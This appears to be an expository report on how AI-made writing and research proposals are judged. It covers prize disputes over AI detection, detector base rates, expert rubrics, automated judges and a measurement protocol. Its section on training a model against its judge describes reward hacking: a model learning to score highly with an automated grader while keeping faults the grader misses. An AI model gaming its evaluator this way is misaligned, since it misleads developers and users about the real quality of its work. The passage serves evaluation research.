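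Japan's Hoshi award, which allows AI, is unusual because its organizers counted the AI entries. In 2026 they classed 491 of 2,107 entries (23%) as partly AI-created, and said that three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. If AI use made no difference to an entry's chances, the probability of three or more such winners would be about 4%. But one of the three is *Genome Tower*, which used AI only lightly. If it is counted as a non-AI entry, two of the four winners used AI, and the probability of at least two is about 23%. Both probabilities are inexact, because some of the 491 entries may have used AI just as lightly and the total may include entries from other divisions. The contest also wasn't blind if the judges could see who had declared AI use.

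An earlier Hoshi winner shows that the label "AI-assisted" can be misleading. Kamome Ashizawa made 101 stories with AI in three weeks, and one of them won an excellence award in 2022. Ashizawa had written most of that story, although AI had written most of the other hundred.

### The Commonwealth and Caine prizes

In May 2026 the magazine *Granta* published "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers soon accused him of using AI. According to Kejera (2026) in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, the commercial detector Pangram then checked every winning story since 2012 and found at least some AI use in Nazir's and two others. Critics also pointed to odd lines, such as "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men", which Dancey-Downs calls confusing in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*.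 Strange images are weak evidence of AI use, because human writers produce them too.

The Commonwealth Foundation investigated and said it was satisfied that Nazir had not used AI. It named him the overall winner on 30 June, as Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports. *Granta* decided to stop entering partnerships that give it no editorial control.

The Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar accusation in October. Days after the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won with "The Blue Fighter", *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged the whole story except an excerpt from another author's poem (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story, about a family in economic hardship, was entirely his own work and drew on his own life.

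The organizers reviewed the case for a month and summarize their review on the Caine Prize's *Press* page. They interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts. Kundizeza had made four Word documents before the final version, with up to 27 hours of writing and editing, between April and June 2025. The review found no evidence that he used generative AI to produce the story, and the award stands.

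Draft histories can't show where every sentence came from, but they are more direct evidence of how someone wrote a story than the style of the finished text. Given the organizers' findings, neither story can count as a success for AI.

### The Goncourt longlist

The third dispute went against the author. An anonymous account on X accused the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien of using AI to write nearly all of his novel *C'était ça ou mourir*, which had won a prize from the French retail chain Fnac. In September the Académie Goncourt removed the novel from its longlist of sixteen. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that the academy considered the book, in all likelihood, very largely the product of AI. Glorieux's *Quebec author dropped from Goncourt amid AI, plagiarism allegations* (2026) reports that the academy also cited allegations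 of plagiarism in Orélien's earlier work.

Orélien denied that AI had written any sentence of the novel. He said he had used AI for research, and he admitted the earlier plagiarism.

On 14 October, his Canadian publisher, Boréal, said it had nothing that established AI use with certainty (Le Nouvelliste, *L'éditeur québécois Boréal maintient son soutien à Thélyson Orélien*, 2026). On 21 October it ended its relationship with him, saying new evidence indicated AI use in the writing process, contrary to his repeated assurances (La Télé, *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur*, 2026). An outside review had reportedly found traces of AI in the metadata of his working documents. Boréal still didn't know how much AI he had used, and Legouge notes that the traces don't show what the AI did (*Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*, 2026).

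That gap matters more here than whether Orélien broke a rule. If AI wrote most of the novel, the Fnac and Goncourt juries both thought highly of largely AI-written fiction. If it only helped with research or corrected some sentences, their verdicts are very weak evidence about AI prose.

### What a detector's verdict can establish

Someone accused on the strength of a flag needs to know what share of flagged texts really are AI-made. As with AI pictures in an art competition, this depends partly on how common AI texts are to begin with, which statisticians call the base rate. If h is the detector's hit rate, f its false-alarm rate and b the base rate, then:

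share of flagged texts that are AI-made = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a contest receives 1,000 stories and AI wrote 50 of them. A detector that catches 97% of AI texts, as Pangram has in experiments, flags about 48 of these. If it also flags 1% of the human stories, that adds 9 or 10 false alarms, so a person wrote about one in six of the flagged stories.

The 1% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. Desai and colleagues found no false alarms by Pangram in 9,687 human documents, which suggests a rate below about 0.03% for documents like those. The rate may be higher for literary fiction. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that *The Atlantic* defended its article by pointing out that Pangram had scored all 25 previous Caine winners as fully human. Checking similar stories was sensible, but the sample was small. A detector that wrongly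 flagged 11% of such stories would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 25.

| False-alarm rate | 1% of stories are AI-made | 5% are AI-made | 20% are AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 49% | 84% | 96% |
| 11% | 8% | 32% | 69% |

The table shows the percentage of flagged stories that AI wrote. These percentages apply when the reader knows nothing else about the stories. A writer's drafts and testimony are further evidence, so the table doesn't give the probability that Kundizeza, or any other writer, used AI.

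Agreement among several detectors is weaker evidence than it seems. Philippe Claudel, president of the Goncourt academy, said in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) that everything pointed the same way, whichever detector was used. But if the detectors were trained on similar texts, they could all mistake an unusual human style for AI writing.

Detectors can also miss AI-written prose. By October, someone had run all eight novels in the Goncourt's second round through Pangram, according to RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026). But Pangram flagged 3% of the fine-tuned prose in Chakrabarty's experiment. If similarly fine-tuned models wrote 20% of novels, a novel that passed would still have a 19.5% chance of having been written by one.

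### Whether the accusations are biased

All the authors in these three disputes are nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR that the pattern is racism. Bias could come from the software or from the people who choose what to check.

The usual evidence of bias in detection software is a 2023 study by a Stanford researcher, which found that many detectors consistently misclassified the writing of non-native English speakers as AI text. Kejera cites it against the detectors used now, but it predates Pangram, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false alarms on non-native writing. The 25 earlier Caine winners are also evidence against a very large bias towards flagging African fiction, though they can't rule out a moderate one. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warns against accusing anyone based on a detector's result alone.

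An unbiased detector can still lead to biased accusations if readers check some groups' work more than others'. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human stories, whoever wrote them, and suspicious readers check 500 stories by African and Caribbean writers but only 100 by everyone else. They would wrongly accuse about five writers in the first group and one in the second. Prize organizers could avoid this by checking either all shortlisted works or none of them.

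### What book buyers complain about

Like juries, buyers can't be sure whether AI wrote a book, and they have less time and no access to drafts. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. Only 38 reviews (4.4%) clearly raised the suspicion. The share was 35% for books about generative AI, but that was 13 of 37 reviews, all about three titles. It was under 6% in each of the other seven categories, which ranged from gardening to computer security.

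Some buyers had good evidence, such as AI-made pictures in a colouring book or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult. Seven of the 36 accusations that the study analysed in detail gave no evidence, and two concerned books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Reviewers who suspected AI complained more about shallow content than other dissatisfied reviewers did. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallowness, 13% of those for books about AI or machine learning also blamed AI, compared with 4% of those for non-technical books.

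These suspicions had no visible effect on sales rank. The 20 suspected books had a median bestseller rank of 5.5, against 7 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The most suspected book had a rating of 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews, although half of its 18 most prominent critical reviews accused it of being AI-written. But every book in the study was a bestseller, so the sample excluded any book that suspicion had kept off the lists.

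The study doesn't establish which of the books AI wrote. It cites separate work on that question by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who ran a detector over 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to Amazon sales records. Books with substantial detected AI text sold on a commercial scale and took top places from books with none, and not one disclosed its use of AI. Detectors are better suited to estimating totals than to accusing individuals, since a few false alarms barely change a total. But sales are a weak measure of quality because people pay for a book before they read it.

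### Losing entries and second juries

A list of winners leaves out the AI entries that lost, so it doesn't show how often AI entries win. We would expect about ten wins from 1,000 AI entries with a 1% chance each, or from 100 with a 10% chance each, and the news coverage would look the same. Of the contests above, only the Hoshi award published a count of its AI entries.

The amount of human help is just as hard to establish afterwards. Rie Kudan, who wrote *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, first guessed that ChatGPT was involved in about 5% of it and later gave a much smaller figure, one page. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, produced a book that won Slovakia's annual prize for original poetry, after two people had trained it on 2,108 Slovak works, selected its poems and lightly edited them. A new French competition, the Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, requires entrants to submit their prompts and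 describe their process. That will document the human share, but the judges can't compare the entries with human work because the competition accepts only AI-written fiction. A 2024 contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara, allowed that comparison by accepting human, machine and mixed entries, and it also required everyone to document how they worked.

A different jury might also have chosen different winners. Kejera, whose own story reached the Commonwealth shortlist in 2020, points out that prizes often rely on volunteers who read hundreds of stories quickly and favour those whose scope is clear within a paragraph or two. That could help AI fiction, which tends to be easy to follow, reach the main judges.

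The main judges' verdicts also depend partly on luck. In Chakrabarty's experiment, the judgments of a panel of three MFA-trained readers would be expected to correlate at about 0.68 with those of a second such panel. If prize juries are equally consistent and their scores follow a bell curve, a story that one jury scores two standard deviations above average, ahead of about 98% of entries, would score at least that high with a second jury only about 19% of the time.

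## Turning expert standards into scores: rubrics and automated judges

A different jury might have picked a different winner, and few organizations can afford even one jury for every AI output they want checked. Researchers have therefore tried to write down experts' standards so that other people or a program can apply them. Written criteria show where a work falls short, but a work can meet them all and still be poor. Language models used as judges have agreed closely with experts on some tasks and done barely better than guessing on others.

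### Expert ratings without set criteria

Long before AI, psychologists who study creativity had to measure quality without an agreed definition. In 1982 Teresa Amabile set out the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which people with experience in a field independently rate the same works by their own idea of creativity, with no set criteria or training to agree. If their ratings agree, the researcher averages them to score each work. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) explains that the technique rests on the view that the best available assessment is the collective judgment of experts in the field.

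The judges compare the works with one another, not with an outside standard. Their ratings can therefore show that one poem is more creative than the rest, but not that any of them deserves publication.

Novices make poor substitutes for experts. In 2008 James Kaufman and colleagues reported that college students' ratings of poems agreed poorly with one another and with experts' ratings of the same poems. Averaging ratings from more novices would make the average steadier, but it could still reflect a different taste from the experts', as it did when general readers compared AI and human prose.

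Experts' judgment isn't equally reliable in every field. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in a 2009 paper that experts' intuition is valid when their field has regular patterns and they have practised with feedback (cited in Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, 2026). A doctor often learns whether a diagnosis was right, but an editor who turns down a story rarely finds out whether readers would have loved it. Agreement among editors is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among doctors.

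### From experts' reasons to fourteen questions

Ratings without criteria don't show why a work scored well or badly, and each new batch of works needs a new panel. Chakrabarty and Laban's team tried to solve both problems for short stories with the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, named after an older set of tests of creative thinking. They asked eight writers and writing teachers how they would measure four qualities from the older tests: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The experts first made suggestions without seeing an example, then refined them after reading a very short story from *The New Yorker*.

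This produced 126 suggestions, many of which meant the same thing. One expert wanted "formal or stylistic novelty", for example, and another wanted an innovative use of form or structure. Three of the researchers each grouped the suggestions independently, then settled on 14 groups through discussion. For each group, they turned the best-worded suggestion into a yes-or-no question. GPT-4 drafted an explanation of each question, which three experts checked and corrected. One question is whether a story has subtext as well as a surface meaning. The experts who disliked the overexplained imitation of Annie Ernaux applied much the same standard.

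To test the questions, the researchers took 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, summarized each in a sentence, and had three language models each write a story from the summary. Ten new experts, including literary agents and professors, read the stories in groups of four without being told who wrote them. Three experts judged each group, answering every question about every story and giving reasons, for a total of 2,016 answers. The table shows how often the experts answered "yes" to six of the questions and to all 14 together.

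| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the pacing feel right? | 8% | 53% | 61% | 94% | 0.39 |
| Is the world believable to the senses? | 17% | 42% | 58% | 94% | 0.33 |
| Does the ending feel earned? | 8% | 19% | 33% | 92% | 0.48 |
| Is there subtext? | 3% | 11% | 6% | 89% | 0.66 |
| Is the form original? | 3% | 8% | 0% | 64% | 0.41 |
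| Are the characters developed enough? | 8% | 17% | 17% | 61% | 0.31 |
| All 14 questions | 9% | 28% | 30% | 85% | 0.41 |

Claude's stories did badly on both characters and subtext, but subtext was the much bigger weakness relative to the human baseline. The published *New Yorker* stories often failed on characters too. Claude's stories passed about a quarter as often as those stories on characters and about a fifteenth as often on subtext.

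These scores are for models that are now long out of date. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models. They tended to write too little, so the researchers had them expand their stories, up to 20 times, until they were about as long as the originals, which may have hurt the pacing. The experts also thought that AI had written more than 80% of the GPT stories, and may have marked those down for it.

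Experts agreed only moderately on individual questions, but the number of questions a story passed correlated at 0.69 between experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as strong agreement and recommend using all 14 questions together. However, the gulf between the published and AI stories could account for the whole figure. The four groups of stories passed 11.9, 1.2, 3.9 and 4.2 questions on average, which gives a variance between groups of about 15.7. If experts could tell the groups apart but didn't agree at all about which stories within a group were better, the correlation would be:

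correlation = 15.7 / (15.7 + variance within groups)

If scores within each group had a variance of 7, typically falling two or three questions above or below the group's average, the correlation would be 0.69. The test clearly separated *New Yorker* stories from those written by 2023 chatbots. This doesn't show that it can rank two good stories, which a magazine editor would need it to do.

### Points and weights

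The 14 questions all count equally, but professional rubrics usually give some criteria more weight. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and attached points to them, with negative points for things a good answer avoids. The score is then:

score = points earned / highest possible points

Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain. A physician might give an answer 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 4 for naming other symptoms to watch for and 3 for using plain language. The physician might also subtract 6 points for recommending a dose of a drug without asking about allergies. The highest possible total is 17. An answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 10/17, or 59%. An answer that does all three but also recommends a dose without asking about allergies scores 11/17, or 65%.

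The riskier answer wins because its strengths earn more points than its fault loses. A rubric writer who considers the fault inexcusable can make it a blocker, which would reduce that answer's score to zero. FrontierCode does this for patches that maintainers would refuse to merge. A blocker is appropriate when the fault makes the work unusable, but a weight is enough if a client would tolerate it.

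Fixed weights make judgments more consistent. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research dating back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that simple mechanical rules often predicted outcomes better than clinicians' unaided judgment. They conclude that experts are most reliable when they follow explicit procedures. But researchers could check those predictions against what later happened, and there is no later outcome for checking whether subtext deserves twice the weight of pacing.

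### Scoring by expert edits

Experts can also assess a work by correcting it. Editors often find it easier to fix a sentence than to rate a page from one to ten, and their corrections show what they objected to. To turn corrections into scores, editors need a list of faults they can use to label each change. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* cites earlier research by Chakrabarty's team that identified common faults in AI prose, including clichés, purple prose, poor sentence structure and unnecessary exposition.

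The simplest score is the number of corrections for a given length:

corrections per 100 words = 100 × corrections / words

If an editor makes 18 corrections to a 450-word AI passage and 6 to a human passage of the same length, the scores are 4.0 and 1.3 corrections per 100 words. If 12 of the 18 corrections remove unnecessary exposition, that exposition accounts for the whole difference in scores.

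A count of editors' corrections treats a misplaced comma and a ruined ending as equal, though weighting corrections by severity can help. A more serious problem is that editors can correct only what is on the page. A passage with little substance may need few corrections, and an editor may replace a hopeless paragraph in a single change. Editors also differ in how much they change. The same editors should therefore also correct human passages, without knowing which passages are human, and say whether they would publish each corrected passage.

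### High marks for poor work

Rubrics leave out whatever their writers didn't think of or couldn't put into words. A story can have sensory detail, a surprising turn and an earned ending and still bore every editor who reads it. Rubrics for factual work can have similar gaps. Goldfarb's team has a standard for rating the sources an AI system cites when it answers questions about the news, based on each source's type and whether a government controls it. Under this standard, an answer that cites only scholarly articles could score very well even if none of them supports its claims. The team has a separate standard for factual accuracy but hasn't finished validating it.

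Researchers can guard against this by also asking experts for an overall judgment. In the creative-writing study, the experts answered the questions and then ranked the four stories in each group. They ranked the *New Yorker* story first 89% of the time, so their rankings mostly agreed with their answers.

GPT-4's and Claude's stories passed nearly the same number of questions, but experts ranked Claude's second almost twice as often as GPT-4's, and put Claude's first in three of the four rankings that the *New Yorker* story didn't win. Claude's stories may have had a quality that none of the 14 questions covers. But the experts were also more likely to think that an amateur had written Claude's stories than that AI had, so they may have ranked GPT-4's lower because they recognized them as AI-made. An overall ranking can reflect qualities the rubric missed, but also things a rubric is right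 to exclude, such as who the experts think wrote the story.

The experts ranked the stories after answering 56 questions about them, which may have shifted their preferences towards the rubric. Having the stories ranked by other experts who have never seen the rubric would give a more independent check.

Overall judgments can't replace separate scores, because they don't show where a work is strong or weak. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research plans with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. A single verdict on each plan would have hidden this difference, which would matter to a university deciding which part of a project to give to AI.

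### Automated judges with expert guidance

Expert judging is expensive even with a rubric. Experts were paid $80 to judge each group of four stories, which took up to two and a half hours, so the 36 assessments cost about $2,900. A language model can answer the same 14 questions in seconds, but when Chakrabarty and Laban's team gave three models the questions and explanations, the models' answers had almost no correlation with the experts'.

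Goldfarb and colleagues at Forum AI, which builds automated judges based on experts' standards, had much better results with a narrower task. They first interview senior practitioners and ask them to explain what they think of real AI answers, because people often find it hard to state their principles in the abstract. A small group then drafts a standard from reasoning that recurs across the interviews, and a wider set of experts tries it out. When these experts keep disagreeing about a criterion, the group rewrites it.

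A judge sorts each news source into one of six types (primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal) and marks whether a government controls it. The Russian broadcaster RT counts as controlled, but the publicly funded BBC doesn't because it is editorially independent. A formula from the expert panel turns these labels into a score from 0 to 100 for the whole answer.

Political neutrality was harder to define, and the experts settled on a flowchart that starts with the type of request. If the user asked for an argument for one side, making it counts as neutral and refusing doesn't. If the question contains a false premise, a neutral answer has to correct it without overcorrecting.

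Before automating anything, the team checked whether two experts who hadn't written the standards could apply them consistently. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which works much like κ, and wanted at least 0.67. The experts reached 0.83 on the type of source, 0.69 on government control and 0.72 on neutrality. They fell just short, at 0.65, on whether an answer that wasn't neutral leaned left or right. Without this check, a low score for the automated judge could mean either that the judge is poor or that the standard is too vague for anyone to follow.

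The team built the judge only after that, adjusting it until its verdicts matched experts' labels on a set of answers. They didn't change the standards at this stage, since that would have fitted the experts' labels to the judge. They then tested the judge on answers they hadn't used for the adjustments.

For comparison, they asked two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to devise their own way of rating sources. The expert-guided judge also ran on Claude Code.

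| Agreement with experts | Claude Code with expert guidance | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying bad sources (κ) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking sources (rank correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Ranking whole answers (rank correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in an answer's score, out of 100 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

Expert guidance clearly helped, but the comparison was lopsided. The agents working alone got a minimal description of the task, some unlabeled examples and one chance to revise. Nobody told them the experts' definition of a bad source, which included any commercial, informal or government-controlled source. A new human employee with the same instructions might also have done badly. The low scores show that a model can't guess an organization's standard, but they leave open whether it could apply the standard once somebody explained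 it. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of the written standards from that of the labeled examples.

Even the guided judge was much better on single sources than on whole answers. An answer's score is the average for its sources, and these averages probably vary less than the scores of individual sources, so a few wrong labels can change the ranking. With an average error of almost 13 points, the judge could find the worst sources in a thousand answers, but using it to choose the better of two similar answers would be risky.

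### Judging research proposals: TASTE

Models have done worse at judging work whose quality depends on what will turn out to be important. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field then scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on the idea, the approach and overall, with four researchers assigned to each question.

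At first, when one of the researchers preferred one proposal to another, a second agreed only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. An analysis of the discussions attributed 17% of disagreements to misreading the proposal and 9% to not knowing about earlier work, both of which discussion can settle. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. A rubric with fixed weights would remove this last kind of disagreement, but only by adopting one side's view.

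After the discussions, researchers who said they were strongly confident agreed with colleagues from the other pair 68% of the time, up from 59% before. Baig and colleagues attribute this level of agreement to the discussion and the confidence filter together. The discussion did little on its own, since agreement across all levels of confidence was 49% afterwards. The rise among strongly confident judgments could be chance, because there were only about 70 comparisons at each stage.

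For the benchmark, the researchers kept only strongly confident judgments in which the two proposals' overall scores differed by at least two points, and they allowed no proposal to appear in more than ten pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs. A stricter calculation, which uses only the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%. These pairs are the clearest cases. Experts would agree much less on an ordinary pair of proposals, and a model's agreement with them would mean little.

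The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points. That is only slightly better than guessing, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would also score about 60% on average. Two other results suggest that Fable's score wasn't just luck. It rose from 48% to 60% as the model did more reasoning, and it was 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

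Those figures imply that Fable got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. In these pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to choose the one that answered it more directly, although the rubric instructed both the models and the researchers not to focus on this. When Baig's team removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. An automated judge can therefore be given the right criteria and still apply a different one.

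Showing examples of the researchers' preferences to the models helped some models but not others. Many learned which techniques a particular researcher liked, which does not help in judging a new kind of proposal.

Newer models haven't closed the gap. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the benchmark, and two newer models scored near chance while GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, a score slightly below 50% can easily result from random variation, but a score far below 50% would mean that the model had learned to pick what these researchers reject.

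### When the experts may be wrong

TASTE measures agreement with experts, so a model that judged better than they do would lose marks for it. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and each expert finds it with probability e, independently of the others. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = e² + (1 − e)²

Agreement of 77% corresponds to an e of about 0.87. A perfect judge would therefore match the labels on only 87% of the pairs, and its correct answers on the other 13% would be scored as errors. Ten researchers with similar training probably share some mistakes, which would lower the 87% further.

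When later results can show which judgments about research were right, they are a better standard than anyone's preference. *TasteVal* (2026) scores such judgments against experimental results, and the best model did better than human experts. The two benchmarks don't contradict each other, because predicting which experiment will work is a different skill from deciding which one is worth doing, and a model may have learned a lot about the first from published results. But the comparison shows that low agreement with experts doesn't always reflect a weakness in the model.

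A literary magazine usually has no such result to wait for, so an automated judge is useful only to the extent that it predicts the editors' decisions.

### Prompts, order and other influences

An automated judge's pass rate can depend heavily on the wording of its prompt. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, using experts' labels as one of its reference standards. With a standard prompt, the open model Llama 3.3 70B recognized 5.4% of the unsound proposals and approved all the sound ones. With an aggressive prompt, it recognized 55.6% of the unsound proposals but also rejected 25.6% of the sound ones.

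With "unsound" as the answer to detect, the second pair of rates gives a d′ of 0.80, about the same as the artists' in the blogger's quiz on AI art. The aggressive prompt mostly made the model more likely to answer "unsound" overall. The share of work that "passes" an automated judge therefore depends partly on the prompt, unless the organization reporting it has set the judge's strictness by comparing its decisions with experts'.

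The order in which a model sees two works can also affect its judgment. In TASTE, swapping the proposals changed the probability that a model gave to its preferred one by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig's team averaged the results from both orders. Position can also skew the benchmark itself. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of good and bad examples of visual, brand, book and technology design. At first, the good example was on the same side in 91.6% of the pairs, so a model could have scored 91.6% by always choosing that side. Randomizing the sides reduced this to about 50%. Wu and colleagues also removed filenames that hinted at the answer and scored models only against experts' labels, because online attention isn't a measure of craft.

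Random order doesn't remove every bias. Models also tend to prefer their own output, as Hong found at Epoch AI, and to change their verdicts when the stated author changes. Using a judge from a different developer and hiding the author labels reduces both risks.

### Training a model against its judge

Once a judge is fast and cheap, developers have reason to use its scores in training as well as in testing. Baig and colleagues note that rubrics can already serve as a training signal. Training on a judge's scores creates the same problem as training on human raters' approval, because a model can score higher while keeping, or even adding, faults the judge misses.

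A hypothetical example shows how much this could mislead a developer. Suppose experts and an automated judge both assess 1,000 outputs from a model before and after it trains on the judge's scores. The judge accepts all acceptable work, so its only mistake is to accept some faulty work as well.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable outputs | 600 | 650 |
| Outputs with faults the judge detects | 360 | 50 |
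| Outputs with faults the judge misses | 40 | 300 |
| Judge's pass rate | 64% | 95% |
| Experts' pass rate | 60% | 65% |
| Agreement between judge and experts (κ) | 0.92 | 0.18 |

The judge's pass rate makes the model look nearly perfect, but the experts would accept only 5 percentage points more of its work than before. The judge hasn't changed, and its κ of 0.92 was correct for the old outputs. The faults it misses were rare in those outputs, but training has made them common.

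The example exaggerates for clarity, and in practice a model might find it easier to improve its work than to exploit the judge. Still, there are signs that the problem is real. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at targeting what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This impression is based on users' reports rather than measurement, and it doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model.

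Keeping the test questions secret helps only partly. Goldfarb's team publish their standards but not their test questions, so that developers can't train models on the questions. But a model trained on the judge's scores for any questions can still learn what earns a high score.

Developers therefore have to check the judge against experts again, using new outputs from the trained model, because the old labeled set contains the old model's faults. The experts should concentrate on work that the judge passed, which contains any faults it missed, and shouldn't see the judge's scores. In the example, 300 of the 950 works that pass after training are unacceptable, so a random sample of ten of those 950 would include at least one unacceptable work about 98% of the time.

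Rare faults take a larger sample to rule out. If experts accept all n randomly chosen works, the true share of bad ones could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. After ten acceptable works, the failure rate could still be roughly a quarter, and it takes about 300 to show that the rate is below 1%. If the experts find a new kind of fault, the developer can add it to the rubric and retrain the model, but the next model will need the same check.

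## How to measure the gap: a protocol and a worked example

The main experiments each measured only part of the gap between lay and expert verdicts. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed the same passages to general readers and trained writers, but asked only which of two passages was better. METR compared AI patches with accepted human ones, but only maintainers judged them. Measuring the gap directly requires every group to judge the same works, including some accepted human work. Suppose a magazine wants to know whether AI-written short stories meet its standard, and how far its readers and editors differ about them.

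### Choosing the standard and the works

The magazine should first write down the question judges will answer, such as "Would you publish this story without further changes?" Readers and editors then both answer that question. If the magazine chooses a standard after seeing the results, it can pick the one that gives the answer it hoped for.

It then writes 100 briefs and keeps the model's first story for each. A large sample can't make up for biased selection. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows this with chatbot responses that users had graded. The researchers drew rejected responses about twice as often as others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals missed the true value much more than 5% of the time.

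Hand-picking outputs is reasonable if the question is about the AI work that people publish. Pavão ran each prompt several times, kept the most realistic pictures and disclosed this. A magazine that does the same should report how many drafts it made for each story it kept, and who chose the stories.

The other 100 works are stories that comparable magazines have accepted, with good evidence that people wrote them. The magazine should draw these at random too. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) had experts rate five AI-written papers mixed with 15 human ones from three conferences, but it gave priority to highly cited human papers, which made the test harder than a comparison with ordinary accepted papers. Even ordinary accepted stories represent the standard for publication, not the average writer's work, because editors have already selected them. To compare AI with average writers,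 the magazine would also need a random sample of its submissions.

Judges shouldn't see authors' names or revealing filenames. The medical researchers also removed the original fonts and layouts from the human papers. This makes sense for papers, but a test of slide decks has to keep the layout because it is part of the work. Authorship labels swayed people's choices in Haverals and Martin's experiment. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that an AI label didn't change the average ratings of short fiction, though the study used only two stories of about 200 words for its 254 participants. Hiding authorship takes little effort, so the magazine should do it despite the mixed evidence.

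### Asking about origin last

The magazine needs lay judges, domain experts and experienced AI users. Some people will belong to more than one group, so it should ask every judge how much AI writing they read or edit. Otherwise, a difference between readers and editors might arise only because the editors have seen more AI prose.

Each judge assesses the stories in three stages. First, they read stories one at a time and accept or reject each. Next, they see pairs of stories written to the same brief and choose the one they prefer. Finally, after the last pair, they say which stories they think AI wrote. Asking this after each story would prompt them to look for AI in the next one. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written text less when they believe a collection mixes human and AI work. The magazine should therefore not mention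 AI until the third stage, but should tell judges at the start that it will explain the full purpose later.

*MedCaseAgent* (2026), a test of AI-written medical case reports, reversed this order. Its 32 clinicians said which report in each pair they thought was AI-written before choosing the one they preferred. A clinician who has just labeled a report as AI-written may hold that against it. Asking about origin last protects the verdicts on quality, but not the guesses about origin. Chen and colleagues warn that the two answers will be linked in either order, so judges may still attribute the stories they liked to humans. If detection matters in its own right, the magazine should test it with separate judges.

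A few practice stories and a limit of about 25 per session would be sensible, because *Can Humans Tell?* reports that people became more accurate over their first 15 to 20 texts and less accurate after about 30. Sessions can also be too short. The clinicians judged only five pairs each, and the researchers counted anyone with three or fewer right answers as unable to tell the reports apart consistently. Someone who is right two-thirds of the time would be put in that group 54% of the time.

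Each judge should also get the stories in a different random order. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, points out that using one order for everyone mixes the effects of order with those of the items.

### The invented result

The gap compares how often each group accepts AI work, relative to how often it accepts human work:

gap = (AI acceptance rate / human acceptance rate) for lay judges − (AI acceptance rate / human acceptance rate) for experts

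Suppose each story gets one verdict from a reader and one from an editor, with these results:

| Judges | AI stories accepted | Human stories accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay judges | 80 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 103% |
| Experts | 34 of 100 | 68 of 100 | 50% |

The gap is 103 − 50 = 53 points. Comparing only the AI stories would give 80 − 34 = 46 points, but part of that difference comes from editors being stricter about every story. Dividing by the human baseline allows for this.

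If a group accepts a share a of the AI works and a share h of the human works, with n works of each kind, the standard error of its ratio is about:

standard error = (a / h) × √[(1 − a) / (na) + (1 − h) / (nh)]

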